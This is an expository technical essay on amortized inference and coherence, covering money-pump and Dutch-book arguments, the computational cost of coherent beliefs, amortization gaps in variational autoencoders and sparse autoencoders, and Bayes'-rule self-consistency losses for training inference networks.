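# Amortized inference and coherence learned in training

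## The claim that training can pay for coherence once

Amortized inference is a technique from statistics and machine learning in which a function, usually a neural network, learns from many example problems and then answers new problems of the same kind with almost no computation. Coherence is an older idea from the theory of probability and rational choice. An agent is coherent when all its beliefs and choices could come from one probability distribution and one ranking or utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes). Making every new belief or choice fit all the others takes computation, often more than an agent can do at the moment of deciding. The amortization claim is that this computation can be done once, in training, so that the trained policy doesn't have to repeat it at every decision.

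### Preferences, bets and sure losses

A policy is a function that takes a situation and returns a choice, or a probability for each choice. For example, a policy for buying umbrellas might be to buy if the forecast chance of rain is above 40% and the price is below $15. If the chance of rain is 60%, this policy returns "buy" at $12 and "don't buy" at $20. The definition doesn't mention reasoning, so a lookup table and a person who thinks for an hour before choosing are both policies.

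A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Anyone who ranks options by a single number, such as an amount of money, has transitive preferences. Intransitive preferences can still seem sensible to the person who has them. The Cambridge University Press book *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases takes the cup with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

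Someone with cyclic preferences like these can be turned into a money pump. In the book's main example, set in 1955, a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The candidate starts with the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap back to the full professorship. The candidate considers each trade an improvement but ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

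A candidate who knows the three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one, see where the trades lead, and stop after the first. But the book rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The candidate may now pay a small fee at the start to keep the full professorship for good. A candidate who refuses may take the associate post for good, and one who refuses that too chooses freely between the assistant post and the full professorship. At that last step the candidate would pick the assistant post. Foreseeing this, the candidate would take the associate post one step earlier. The candidate therefore pays the fee at the start, preferring a full professorship minus a small fee to the associate post. Refusing all three offers would have kept the same job without the fee.

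Transitivity is one of the four axioms from which expected-utility theory follows. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, with indifference allowed. Independence concerns gambles: if the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a 30% chance of X (and otherwise Z) to a 30% chance of Y (and otherwise the same Z). Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them. An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if each outcome o had a number u(o) and it always preferred the gamble with the larger sum of probability times u(o). The axioms therefore compress preferences over infinitely many gambles into one list of numbers, one per outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity it offers only something close to a money pump.

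The Dutch book is the equivalent of the money pump for beliefs. It is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. The agent pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 and gets back $1 either way.

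Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this approach to probability, called degrees of belief "coherent" if they allow no Dutch book. The longer article of the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the two theorems behind the term. If an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If the prices obey the axioms, no such set exists (Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this second theorem in 1955). An agent whose prices break the axioms may still never lose money. It can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may meet a confused one who takes the wrong side of the bets and gives it a guaranteed gain. The Dutch book is probably best read as a symptom of inconsistency, since it proves that the agent's numbers can't all come from one distribution.

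### Why fitting together is expensive

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example that shows why coherence takes computation. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three particular genes. Data show that each gene is present in 60% of patients with the disease. These patients therefore have an average of 1.8 of the genes, but the doctor's hypothesis requires at least two, so the doctor's beliefs are incoherent. Removing any one of the three figures would make the remaining beliefs coherent, so the incoherence can't be traced to a single belief.

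A bookmaker can make the doctor lose money whichever of the eight possible combinations of the three genes a patient has. The doctor sells three bets at 60 cents each, one per gene, that pay $1 if the patient has that gene. The doctor also buys three bets at $1 each, one per pair of genes, that pay $1 if the patient has at least one of the two. If the patient has exactly two genes, the doctor breaks even on the pair bets but collects $1.80 and pays out $2 on the single-gene bets, losing 20 cents. If the patient has one gene, the doctor gains 80 cents on the single-gene bets but loses $1 on the pair the patient lacks, again losing 20 cents overall. If the patient has none of the genes or all three, the doctor loses $1.20.

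The number of possible worlds doubles with each further yes-or-no statement, so n statements give 2ⁿ worlds. A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution over those worlds produces all the probabilities at once. Finger explains that deciding whether such a distribution exists is NP-complete, as are many other problems for which nobody has a fast general method. It stays NP-complete even in cases where checking plain logical consistency is easy. A distribution over at most k + 1 worlds is enough to show that k probabilities are coherent, but finding one can be hard. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto estimate in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that trying every possibility for 100 statements, at a millionth of a second per possibility, could take more than 40 quadrillion years. Good algorithms skip most of the possibilities on most problems. The three psychologists suggest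 that people cope by keeping their beliefs in separate compartments, which gives them some chance of consistency within each compartment but leaves conflicts between compartments unnoticed.

An agent that computes all its answers from one explicit probability distribution and one explicit utility function doesn't need to compare them with one another, because they can't conflict. But it must instead use computation to sum over worlds for each probability and search over options for each choice.

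Twenty separate decisions with three options each have 60 options in total but about 3.5 billion combinations. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara considers goals that treat the decisions as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different assets. Camara shows that maximizing expected utility for such goals is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) unless the utility function is a sum with a separate term for each decision. The problem is therefore NP-hard for an investor who cares about total income, unless that investor is indifferent to risk.

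Results like this concern the worst case, so a natural objection is that an agent could choose well on 99% of menus and accept worse choices on the rest. Camara grants in *Tractable Choice*, a later summary, that this may be perfectly reasonable behavior. But it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time, so anyone who wants to call it rational has to loosen the definition. This matters for trained policies, which tend to be right in most cases but not all.

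### Paying per decision or paying in advance

Direct computation works out the answer to each case as it arises, by search, optimization or explicit reasoning. Amortized computation trains a function once on many cases, then uses it to answer each new case with little further computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large purchase by spreading its cost over the years of use. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used it for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly.

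A year later Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. They suspected that people instead reuse earlier work. In their first experiment 146 people judged how likely various officers in a military hierarchy were to defect, and one of the questions was a component of a harder one. People's answers to the easier question predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28), but only when they met the easier question first. In a second experiment, people who had met the easier question first also answered the harder one faster. Reuse saved time and linked the answers, which helps consistency but can also carry an error from the first answer into the second.

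In current statistical practice, the trained function is usually a neural network that learns from simulated data. In *From Mice to Trains*, Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) draw sets of parameters at random, simulate a network of contacts or transport links from each set, and train a model to recover the parameters from the simulated links. The same trained model can then infer the parameters for many datasets, with one pass for each. The standard direct method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws a long chain of samples for every new dataset.

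Whether this saves anything depends on how often the function gets used. Suppose training costs T, a direct answer costs d, and a trained answer costs f, all in the same unit. N decisions cost N·d by direct computation and T + N·f by the trained function. Training is cheaper once

T + N·f < N·d, that is, once N > T/(d − f),

provided that f is smaller than d. If it isn't, training never pays. With T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and f = 0.01, the break-even point is 1,000,000/9.99, or about 100,100 decisions. At 10,000 decisions the trained function has cost about 100 units per answer, ten times the direct price. At a million it has cost 1.01.

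This threshold varies enormously in practice. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) gives an example at the low end, a network that analyzes pairs of stars that periodically eclipse each other. Fitting one pair by MCMC typically takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores, while the trained network takes 0.45 milliseconds on one graphics chip. Training took about 300,000 simulations, roughly as many as one MCMC fit needs. Counting only simulations, T is about equal to d, and the network has saved as many simulations as its training used by about the second pair of stars. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives an example at the high end, a method that speeds up an image-recognition model by a factor of 1.47. It saves about 27 of the 85 milliseconds that each batch of images used to take, but adds 3.4 hours of training,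 so the time saved matches the extra training time after about 453,000 batches.

The compute d that the direct method needs is also partly a matter of choice. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate text, DNA or proteins by gradually filling in a masked sequence. To judge how promising a half-finished sequence is, the direct method completes it M times and scores the results, so a more accurate judgment takes proportionally more compute. The paper's trained replacement adds less than 5% to the compute of a single pass through the generating model, regardless of M. The more accurate the direct method has to be, the fewer uses it takes for the compute saved to exceed the compute used in training.

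The formula counts only computation and assumes that the two kinds of answer are equally good, which is often false. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a trade-off in which MCMC is reliably accurate but requires a lot of computation, while amortized inference is nearly instant but has limited reliability for any particular dataset. If a policy saves nine units per decision but occasionally falls into a money pump, the losses may cancel out the savings.

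### Four premises

The amortization claim goes through if four things are true:

1. Coherence belongs to the whole map from situations to choices, so a fixed function can have it.
2. Training can find such a function for the choices it covers.
3. What holds for those choices also holds for the ones the policy meets later.
4. There are enough decisions to repay the training.

Premise 1 looks the safest, since no single choice is incoherent by itself. Taking the assistant professorship over the full one costs the agent $60 only if it also prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. Camara makes the same point about choice axioms in general, which restrict how choices vary across menus but leave the choice from any one menu open. An agent that reasons afresh every time and stays coherent would not refute the premise, because that agent is also a map from situations to choices. A refutation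 would have to show that coherence depends on something a fixed function can't take as input or store. The umbrella policy has a small problem of this sort. Its inputs omit whether the buyer already owns an umbrella, so on a rainy day it will keep buying umbrellas at $12 each until the shop runs out.

On one reading premise 2 is trivial, because a fast algorithm can memorize the best answer to every menu on a finite list, as Camara notes. Coherence alone is also easy to achieve. For example, a policy that always takes the least expensive option is perfectly coherent and mostly useless. The premise has content only if the function must be coherent and also serve the agent's goal. It fails if training leaves cycles among the choices that training covers, or removes them only by giving up on the goal. Camara proves, given standard conjectures about computation, that for many goals no fast policy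 can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and also guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff. Fast policies that break the axioms can guarantee at least half of that payoff. Preparing in advance does not remove the difficulty in general, because one version of the hardness result allows precomputed advice whose length grows only moderately with the menu's, and exact maximization remains infeasible for goals that link too many decisions together. These theorems are about menus of every size, so how much they constrain a policy trained for a bounded range of menus is a separate question.

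A policy would be evidence against premise 3 if it were coherent on its training choices but its later choices conflicted with each other or with the earlier ones. There is a lot of room for this, because a thousand items make 499,500 pairs. A policy trained on 50,000 comparisons has seen about a tenth of them, and each new comparison can complete a cycle with old ones. Both groups of researchers who train on generated examples worry about a related failure. Jedhoff and colleagues warn that when simulated cases differ from real ones, the trained answers become systematically biased. Kim and colleagues found that an earlier way of training their kind of function used examples from the wrong region, and argue that this can make the function inaccurate where the sampler needs it. A single exploitable cycle refutes the strict form of the premise. Testing a looser form, on which the policy is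 coherent nearly all the time, would require a measured failure rate and some judgment of how much harm each failure does.

Premise 4 is false whenever the number of decisions stays below T/(d − f), counting only decisions made before the function goes out of date. If changes in the agent's goals or surroundings require full retraining every 50,000 decisions, a policy with the figures in the example above never saves enough to make up for its training, however long it runs. Checking the trained answers also reduces the saving. A check that takes 5 units per decision raises the threshold from about 100,100 decisions to about 200,400. A high threshold also makes the argument depend more on premise 3, because a policy that needs 200,000 decisions to make up for its training will be used on more cases that the training never covered.

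## How one trained function replaces many separate inferences

Premise 2 is that training can find a suitable function for the cases it covers. This is easiest to examine in probabilistic inference, where we can compare a trained function's answers with exact answers to simple problems.

### Inference as a search

Probabilistic inference works back from an observation x to a hidden quantity z that helped to produce it, as a doctor infers a disease from a test result. A model of the situation consists of a prior p(z), the probability of each hidden value before the observation, and a likelihood p(x | z), the probability of the observation for each hidden value. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hidden value given the observation:

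p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x).

The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the observation, a sum over every possible z. Like the sum over possible worlds in the previous section, it often has too many terms to compute.

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. It starts from a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Each member q has parameters λ (for a normal distribution, its mean and variance). The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q(z) − log p(z | x) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Nobody can minimize it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, set out the standard way around this:

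log p(x) = L(λ; x) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)), where

L(λ; x) = E[log p(z) + log p(x | z) − log q(z)].

E again means the average over values of z drawn from q. The left side doesn't depend on λ, so any change in λ that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. L contains only the prior, the likelihood and q. Since the divergence is never negative, L can't exceed log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, so L is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

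Ordinary variational inference runs this search separately for each of the observations x₁, …, x_N:

for each i, choose λᵢ to maximize L(λᵢ; xᵢ).

In practice, the search takes many small steps uphill, λᵢ ← λᵢ + α∇L, where ∇L is the slope of L at the current λᵢ and α is the step size. This is direct computation because each new observation requires a new search.

### The encoder

An encoder is a function f with its own parameters φ, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and returns λ. Training adjusts φ to do well on all the observations together:

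choose φ to maximize L(f(x₁; φ); x₁) + … + L(f(x_N; φ); x_N).

The objective is the same ELBO, but one search for the network's parameters φ replaces N separate searches, one per observation. After training, inference for a new observation takes a single pass through the network.

The encoder is older than the term "amortized". *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) traces it to the Helmholtz machine of 1995, perhaps the first model to have one. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), Kingma and Welling used standard gradient methods to train an encoder, which they called a "recognition model". Their design became the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains an encoder together with a decoder, the network that generates x from z. Marino and colleagues credit the term "amortized" to Gershman and Goodman. In Gershman and Goodman's account, however, people reuse particular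 answers, whereas an encoder stores only its parameters φ. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) applies the distinction between iterative and amortized inference to decisions. If x is the agent's situation and z is its action, an encoder is a policy in the sense of the previous section. The paper writes both kinds of policy in the notation of variational inference.

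### A worked example

Suppose z has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone takes n measurements of z, each with an error of variance 1, and their average is m. The posterior is

N(nm/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)).

This is because precisions (one divided by the variance) add. The prior and the n measurements each contribute 1, for a total of n + 1, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the n measurements, all weighted equally. If the measurements average m = 2, the posterior is N(1, 1/2) after one measurement and N(1.8, 1/10) after nine.

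An encoder that takes m and n as inputs can be exact, since it only has to represent the two formulas. With m as its only input, it must return the same answer for one measurement as for nine, so it can't be exact for both. Suppose half the training cases with m = 2 have one measurement and half have nine. The single answer with the highest average ELBO then has a mean of about 1.67 and a variance of 1/6, because its precision is the average of the two exact precisions, 2 and 10. That variance is much too small for one measurement and a little too large for nine. A larger network or longer training wouldn't help, because the input doesn't include n.

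The compromise also shifts with the training distribution. If 90% of these cases have nine measurements, the best single answer is about N(1.78, 0.11), which almost ignores the prior for someone with one measurement. If only 10% do, the best answer is about N(1.29, 0.36), which gives nine measurements too little weight. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that people make both kinds of error because they have similarly adapted to the questions they usually meet. In their experiment, changing the mix of questions changed whether people underreacted to the data or to the prior.

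Encoders with incomplete inputs are common in sequence models, and *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists several published examples.

### Three ways to be wrong

The normal family contains the exact posterior in this example. If the posterior had two separate peaks, no normal distribution would match it. The error that remains with the family's best parameters, λ*, is the approximation gap, log p(x) − L(λ*; x).

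The amortization gap is the further loss from using a shared function, L(λ*; x) − L(f(x; φ); x). For the encoder that receives only m = 2, it is 0.66 nats with one measurement and 0.17 with nine, when both are equally common. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.)

An encoder can also fit its training cases perfectly but fail on unfamiliar ones. Suppose an encoder receives m and n, but every training case has n = 1 or n = 9. It could learn the variance as a straight line, 0.55 − 0.05n, which gives exactly 1/2 and 1/10. At n = 11 the line gives a variance of zero, or complete certainty, but the correct variance is 1/12. This error is still formally an amortization gap, but no measurement on the training cases would reveal it.

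Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the approximation and amortization gaps by training VAEs on images, then optimizing λ separately for a sample of the training images. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. With a family of simple normal distributions, the average gaps in nats per image were:

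| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified color photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Each photograph has 3,072 binary values, so a loss of 37 nats is small per value. Still, the shared encoder caused more loss than the simple family did on the two harder datasets. Training with a more flexible family cut the approximation gap on photographs to 1.60 nats but left an amortization gap of 42.12 nats.

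A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But in a related test on images outside the training set, a larger encoder overfitted, and its answers were significantly worse than those of a model with a more flexible family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) concludes that limiting the encoder's capacity can be useful. Together, the two papers suggest that a larger encoder is a good way to reduce errors on familiar cases but is unreliable for new ones.

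Cremer and colleagues also found that the decoder adapts to the encoder's limits. Models trained with normal distributions ended up with true posteriors that were closer to normal, which helps explain the small approximation gaps. In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the decoder ignores z and the encoder returns the prior for every x. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) reports this for an ordinary VAE trained on questions from Yahoo. The encoder's outputs are then coherent and correct for the model, but they contain no information about the text.

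### When the gap can close

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) bases its analysis on the fact that an encoder returns the same output for equal inputs. Let λₙ* be the parameters that ordinary variational inference would find for observation xₙ. The encoder closes the gap with ordinary variational inference on a dataset if f(xₙ; φ) = λₙ* for every n. This requires that the model never need different parameters for equal observations, and that the encoder be flexible enough to represent the function from observations to parameters.

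Margossian and Blei prove that, apart from trivial exceptions, only "simple hierarchical models" guarantee the existence of such a function. In these models each observation xₙ has its own hidden quantity zₙ, independent of the others, and depends on nothing else except some parameters θ that all the observations share:

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) × the product over n of p(zₙ) p(xₙ | zₙ, θ).

Test scores are an example, with zₙ for a pupil's ability, xₙ for the pupil's score and θ for how easy the test is. If the score is normal with mean θ + τzₙ and variance σ², if abilities have the prior N(0, 1), and if nothing is known about θ beforehand, then the best estimate of a pupil's ability is

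τ(xₙ − x̄)/(σ² + τ²),

where x̄ is the average score. The variance is the same for everyone. Two pupils with the same score therefore get the same answer, and an encoder needs only three numbers, two for a straight line and one for the variance. Margossian and Blei simulated 10,000 observations from a model of this form. Ordinary variational inference has to fit 20,000 numbers there, a mean and a variance for each zₙ. The encoder reached the same ELBO in about a tenth as many iterations.

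But the straight line depends on x̄, so a class that takes an easier test needs a different line. The theorem applies to the dataset used for fitting, and Margossian and Blei leave accuracy on new data an open question. It therefore supports premise 2 but provides little evidence about premise 3.

A hidden Markov model doesn't meet the condition, because each hidden quantity depends on the one before. Let zₙ be the weather on day n, and let xₙ record whether a colleague arrives with an umbrella. An umbrella is stronger evidence of rain when the colleague also brings one on the surrounding days, so the same observation can require different inferences about the weather. Adding the neighboring days to the input helps, but Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models nothing less than the whole sequence is enough. Using the whole sequence closes the gap trivially, because the method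 is then no different from ordinary variational inference.

Some models fall between these cases, and a slightly larger input is enough to close the gap. Margossian and Blei simulated a series in which zₙ depends on the previous observation, xₙ₋₁. A network given only xₙ still had a gap with 20 units per layer, while a network given both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ closed it with four units per layer. The gap came from a missing input, as it did for the encoder that doesn't receive n.

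### Refining the encoder's answer

Margossian and Blei suggest checking for a remaining gap by running a few steps of ordinary variational inference from the encoder's answer and seeing whether the ELBO improves. Semi-amortized inference uses the same procedure to do the inference itself, with the encoder proposing λ₀ and K uphill steps on the ELBO refining it.

In the measurement example, the slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean μ of q is n(m − μ) − μ, which includes n, the information the encoder lacked. At the compromise of 1.67, the slope is −1.33 for one measurement and +1.33 for nine, so following it moves each mean toward its correct value. With a step size of 0.1, the mean for nine measurements reaches the correct 1.8 in one step. The mean for one measurement is 1.07 after ten steps, close to the correct value of 1.

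Kim, Wiseman and colleagues also let the training signal pass back through the refinement steps, so that the encoder learns to give good starting points. They tested this on artificial sequences from a known generator, under which the average negative log probability was about 19.63. No model can get below this on average, so scores closer to 19.63 are better. The encoder alone scored 21.77, twenty refinement steps from a random start scored 22.33, and the encoder followed by refinement scored 20.13. The short search from a random start therefore did worse than the encoder alone. The amortization gap is defined against a completed search, which a system short of time may not finish.

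Iterative amortized inference learns the update rule. A network receives the current λ and the slope and returns the next λ, instead of adding a fixed multiple of the slope. Marino and colleagues show that an ordinary encoder is roughly the one-step case. In their tests, the iterative version reduced the negative log probability of handwritten digits from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, a small gain. On word counts from documents, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 323 to 285. It also stayed stable over hundreds of steps after training with only 16.

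Both repairs use more computation per answer. This raises f in the formula N > T/(d − f) from the previous section, so training saves computation overall only after a larger number of decisions. The later discussion of dividing work between training and the moment of choice covers when the extra accuracy justifies the extra computation.

### A dispute about sparse autoencoders

A current dispute over amortization concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder describes each list y as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary W, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. The older method, sparse coding, finds the coefficients h by solving a new problem for each input:

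choose h to minimize ½‖y − Wh‖² + β‖h‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing y. The second, weighted by β, penalizes large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a sparse autoencoder replaces this optimization with one pass through an encoder. The paper also proves that the standard encoder is too simple for accurate sparse inference, even where an accurate solution is possible. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the output is a list of coefficients, not a posterior. This work is therefore evidence about the accuracy lost by using a shared function, and only indirectly about coherence.

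In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (ICLR 2026) attribute several familiar faults of sparse autoencoders to amortization. Some dictionary entries never become active, and others are active almost all the time. Some concepts split across several entries, and some general entries stay inactive when a more specific one takes their place. They found that stronger pressure for sparsity typically made several of these faults worse, while semi-amortized and fully separate inference reduced them significantly. As a compromise that needs less computation, they propose grouping related entries so that amortization is more local.

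Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial data with a known dictionary. Separate optimization for each input worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary, even with 10,000 concepts, but did little better than the encoder when it used the sparse autoencoder's own dictionary. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, although in the published abstract they attribute more of the problem to the amortization gap.

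The two findings may be compatible. The encoder and the dictionary learn together, so poor codes during training could produce a poor dictionary, which replacing the encoder afterwards would not repair. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues warn of the same effect in VAEs. But amortization can't be the whole explanation, because a classical method with no encoder also learned a poor dictionary when there were 5,000 concepts. Sun and colleagues have probably shown that separate inference reduces the faults they measured, but not that amortization is the main cause of those faults.

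### When accurate answers fit together

If an agent has one prior and one likelihood, and its encoder returns the exact posterior for every possible observation, then its beliefs are coherent, because they all come from a single distribution, p(z)p(x | z). Both conditions are necessary, since exact posteriors from models with different priors can contradict each other, and approximate posteriors from a single model can contradict its prior and likelihood.

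Posteriors for different values of x can't conflict on their own, since only one of those values will occur. Conflict arises when the agent also has beliefs about z and x beforehand. Its prior must then equal the average of its posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation:

p(z) = the sum over x of p(x) q(z | x).

Take one measurement from the earlier example and record only whether it is positive. Before the measurement, the probability that z is positive is 50%, and so is the probability of a positive result. The exact posterior probability that z is positive is 75% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, which average to 50%. Now suppose the encoder is one percentage point too high in both cases and returns 76% and 26%. These average to 51%, and a bookmaker can exploit the difference:

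1. Before the measurement, the agent sells for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if z is positive.
2. The agent also makes an even bet of $25 that the result will be positive.
3. After the measurement, the agent buys the ticket back at the encoder's price, $76 or $26.

If the result is positive, the agent loses $26 on the ticket and wins $25 on the bet. If it is negative, the agent gains $24 on the ticket and loses $25 on the bet. The agent loses $1 either way, even though each trade was fair by its own probabilities at the time. The loss is small because the errors are small, but the bookmaker can increase it by raising the stakes or repeating the trades.

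An encoder that returned 76% and 24% would be just as inaccurate, but its errors would be in opposite directions and cancel out. Its answers would average to 50%, and the bookmaker would make nothing from this set of bets. Those answers would still conflict with the likelihood, under which a positive z gives a positive result 75% of the time. An agent that revised its likelihood to 76% would be coherent again, but its model would have changed.

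In their experiment on military officers, Gershman and Goodman also measured this kind of mismatch. They compared each person's answer to the harder question with the answer that Bayes' rule gives from that person's answer to the easier question. The difference was smaller among people who were asked the easier question first, so reuse apparently made the two answers more consistent, whether or not either was correct.

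For a fixed model, the ELBO is a sum with one term per observation, and each term compares one answer with the exact posterior for that observation. Training therefore makes the answers coherent only to the extent that it makes each one accurate, unless the objective also includes a loss built from Bayes' rule that compares the answers with one another.

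## Using Bayes' rule itself as a training target

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives such a loss. For any hidden value z,

p(x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(z | x).

The prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals p(x), so for a given observation x it is the same for every hidden value z. If we replace the posterior with a network's estimate q(z | x) and the ratio varies with z, the estimate is wrong. We can check this without knowing p(x) or the true z.

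Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 9% of people without it. For a positive result, the prior times the likelihood is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for disease and 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 for no disease. These add up to 0.0981, the overall probability of a positive result, so the correct posterior probability of disease is 0.009/0.0981, or 0.0917. Here are the ratios for that answer and for three wrong ones:

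| Answer (probability of disease) | Ratio for disease | Ratio for no disease | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0917 | 0.0981 | 0.0981 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.178 | 1.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 89.1 | 21.2 |

The penalty is the variance of the log of the ratio, with the two hidden values weighted equally. A doctor could calculate the whole table without learning whether a patient had the disease.

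A self-consistency target is a training objective that penalizes a model when its outputs violate an equation that correct outputs would satisfy. Bayes' rule is such an equation for beliefs, and the Bellman equation, covered in the next section, is one for values.

### From the ratio to a loss

Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, turned the ratio into a loss for neural networks:

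loss(x) = Var[log p(z) + log p(x | z) − log q(z | x)].

The variance is over several values of z for the same observation x. The logarithm keeps the loss stable when q is close to zero.

The ELBO in the previous section was the average of the expression in brackets over values drawn from q, while this objective uses its variance. One advantage of the variance is that we know its best possible value, which is zero. The best possible ELBO is log p(x), which is usually unknown, so we can't tell from an ELBO of −100 how much room for improvement is left.

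The loss also penalizes errors that some sets of bets can't exploit. In the previous section, an encoder returned 76% and 24% where the exact answers were 75% and 25%, and the bookmaker's set of bets made no profit from the error. After a positive result, the encoder's ratios are 0.375/0.76 = 0.493 and 0.125/0.24 = 0.521, so the loss is above zero because they differ.

The penalty depends on which values of z go into the variance. Schmitt and colleagues draw them from the network's own current answer, because they expect the largest deviations there. But this can give a bad answer a low penalty. In the disease example, a network that answers 0.999 will almost always draw "disease", and weighting the two hidden values by that answer cuts its penalty from 21.2 to 0.085, which is less than the penalty for the much better answer of 0.5. A network that is completely certain draws only one value,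 so its penalty is zero. Schmitt and colleagues call the network's answers early in training "spectacularly bad", so they leave the loss out at first and add it later.

All this adds computation to training but none to later use, so in the terms of the first section, T goes up and f stays the same. Other researchers apply the same ratio after training to reweight the network's samples for each new observation, which adds computation to every answer. Schmitt and colleagues describe their loss as designed to "pre-pay the cost during the training stage", which is close to a small-scale version of the amortization claim.

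The loss can also reduce the number of simulations needed for training. On a standard test problem whose posterior has two crescent-shaped peaks, a network trained with the added loss on 512 simulations did as well as the ordinary method did with 4,096.

### Why only the correct answer scores zero

A loss is strictly proper if the correct distribution minimizes it and no other distribution does. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, prove that the self-consistency loss is strictly proper when the likelihood is known. The proof is short:

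1. The variance is zero only if the ratio equals some constant A for every z.
2. The network's answer is then q(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / A.
3. Probabilities must add up to 1, so A must equal the sum of p(z) p(x | z) over all z, which is p(x).
4. The answer is therefore p(z) p(x | z) / p(x), the exact posterior.

In the disease example, step 3 requires 0.009/A + 0.0891/A = 1, so A can only be 0.0981.

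The proof requires that the values of z used to compute the variance cover every value that the exact posterior allows. This rules out a network that puts all its probability on one value and so never draws another. The theorem also applies only to a loss of exactly zero, which training rarely reaches. For small errors, Schmitt and colleagues rely on an approximation by Ullrich Köthe, in which the divergence between the exact posterior and the network's answer is proportional to the variance of the ratio (without the logarithm).

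### Training on observations without answers

The usual way to train on simulations is neural posterior estimation, in which z is drawn from the prior, x is simulated from z, and the network learns to give that z a high probability given x. This works well for observations like the simulated ones. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper describing a software package for amortized inference, the network's answer for other observations may no longer match any coherent Bayesian update for the model.

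More simulations from the same prior may not help much, since few of them will land in the unfamiliar region. Nor can a network train in the usual way on real observations, because nobody knows the true z behind them. But the self-consistency loss doesn't need the true z. Schmitt and colleagues had applied it only to simulated observations, and Mishra and colleagues extended it to real ones, with the combined loss

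average of −log q(zₙ | xₙ) over simulated pairs + λ × average of loss(x) over real observations.

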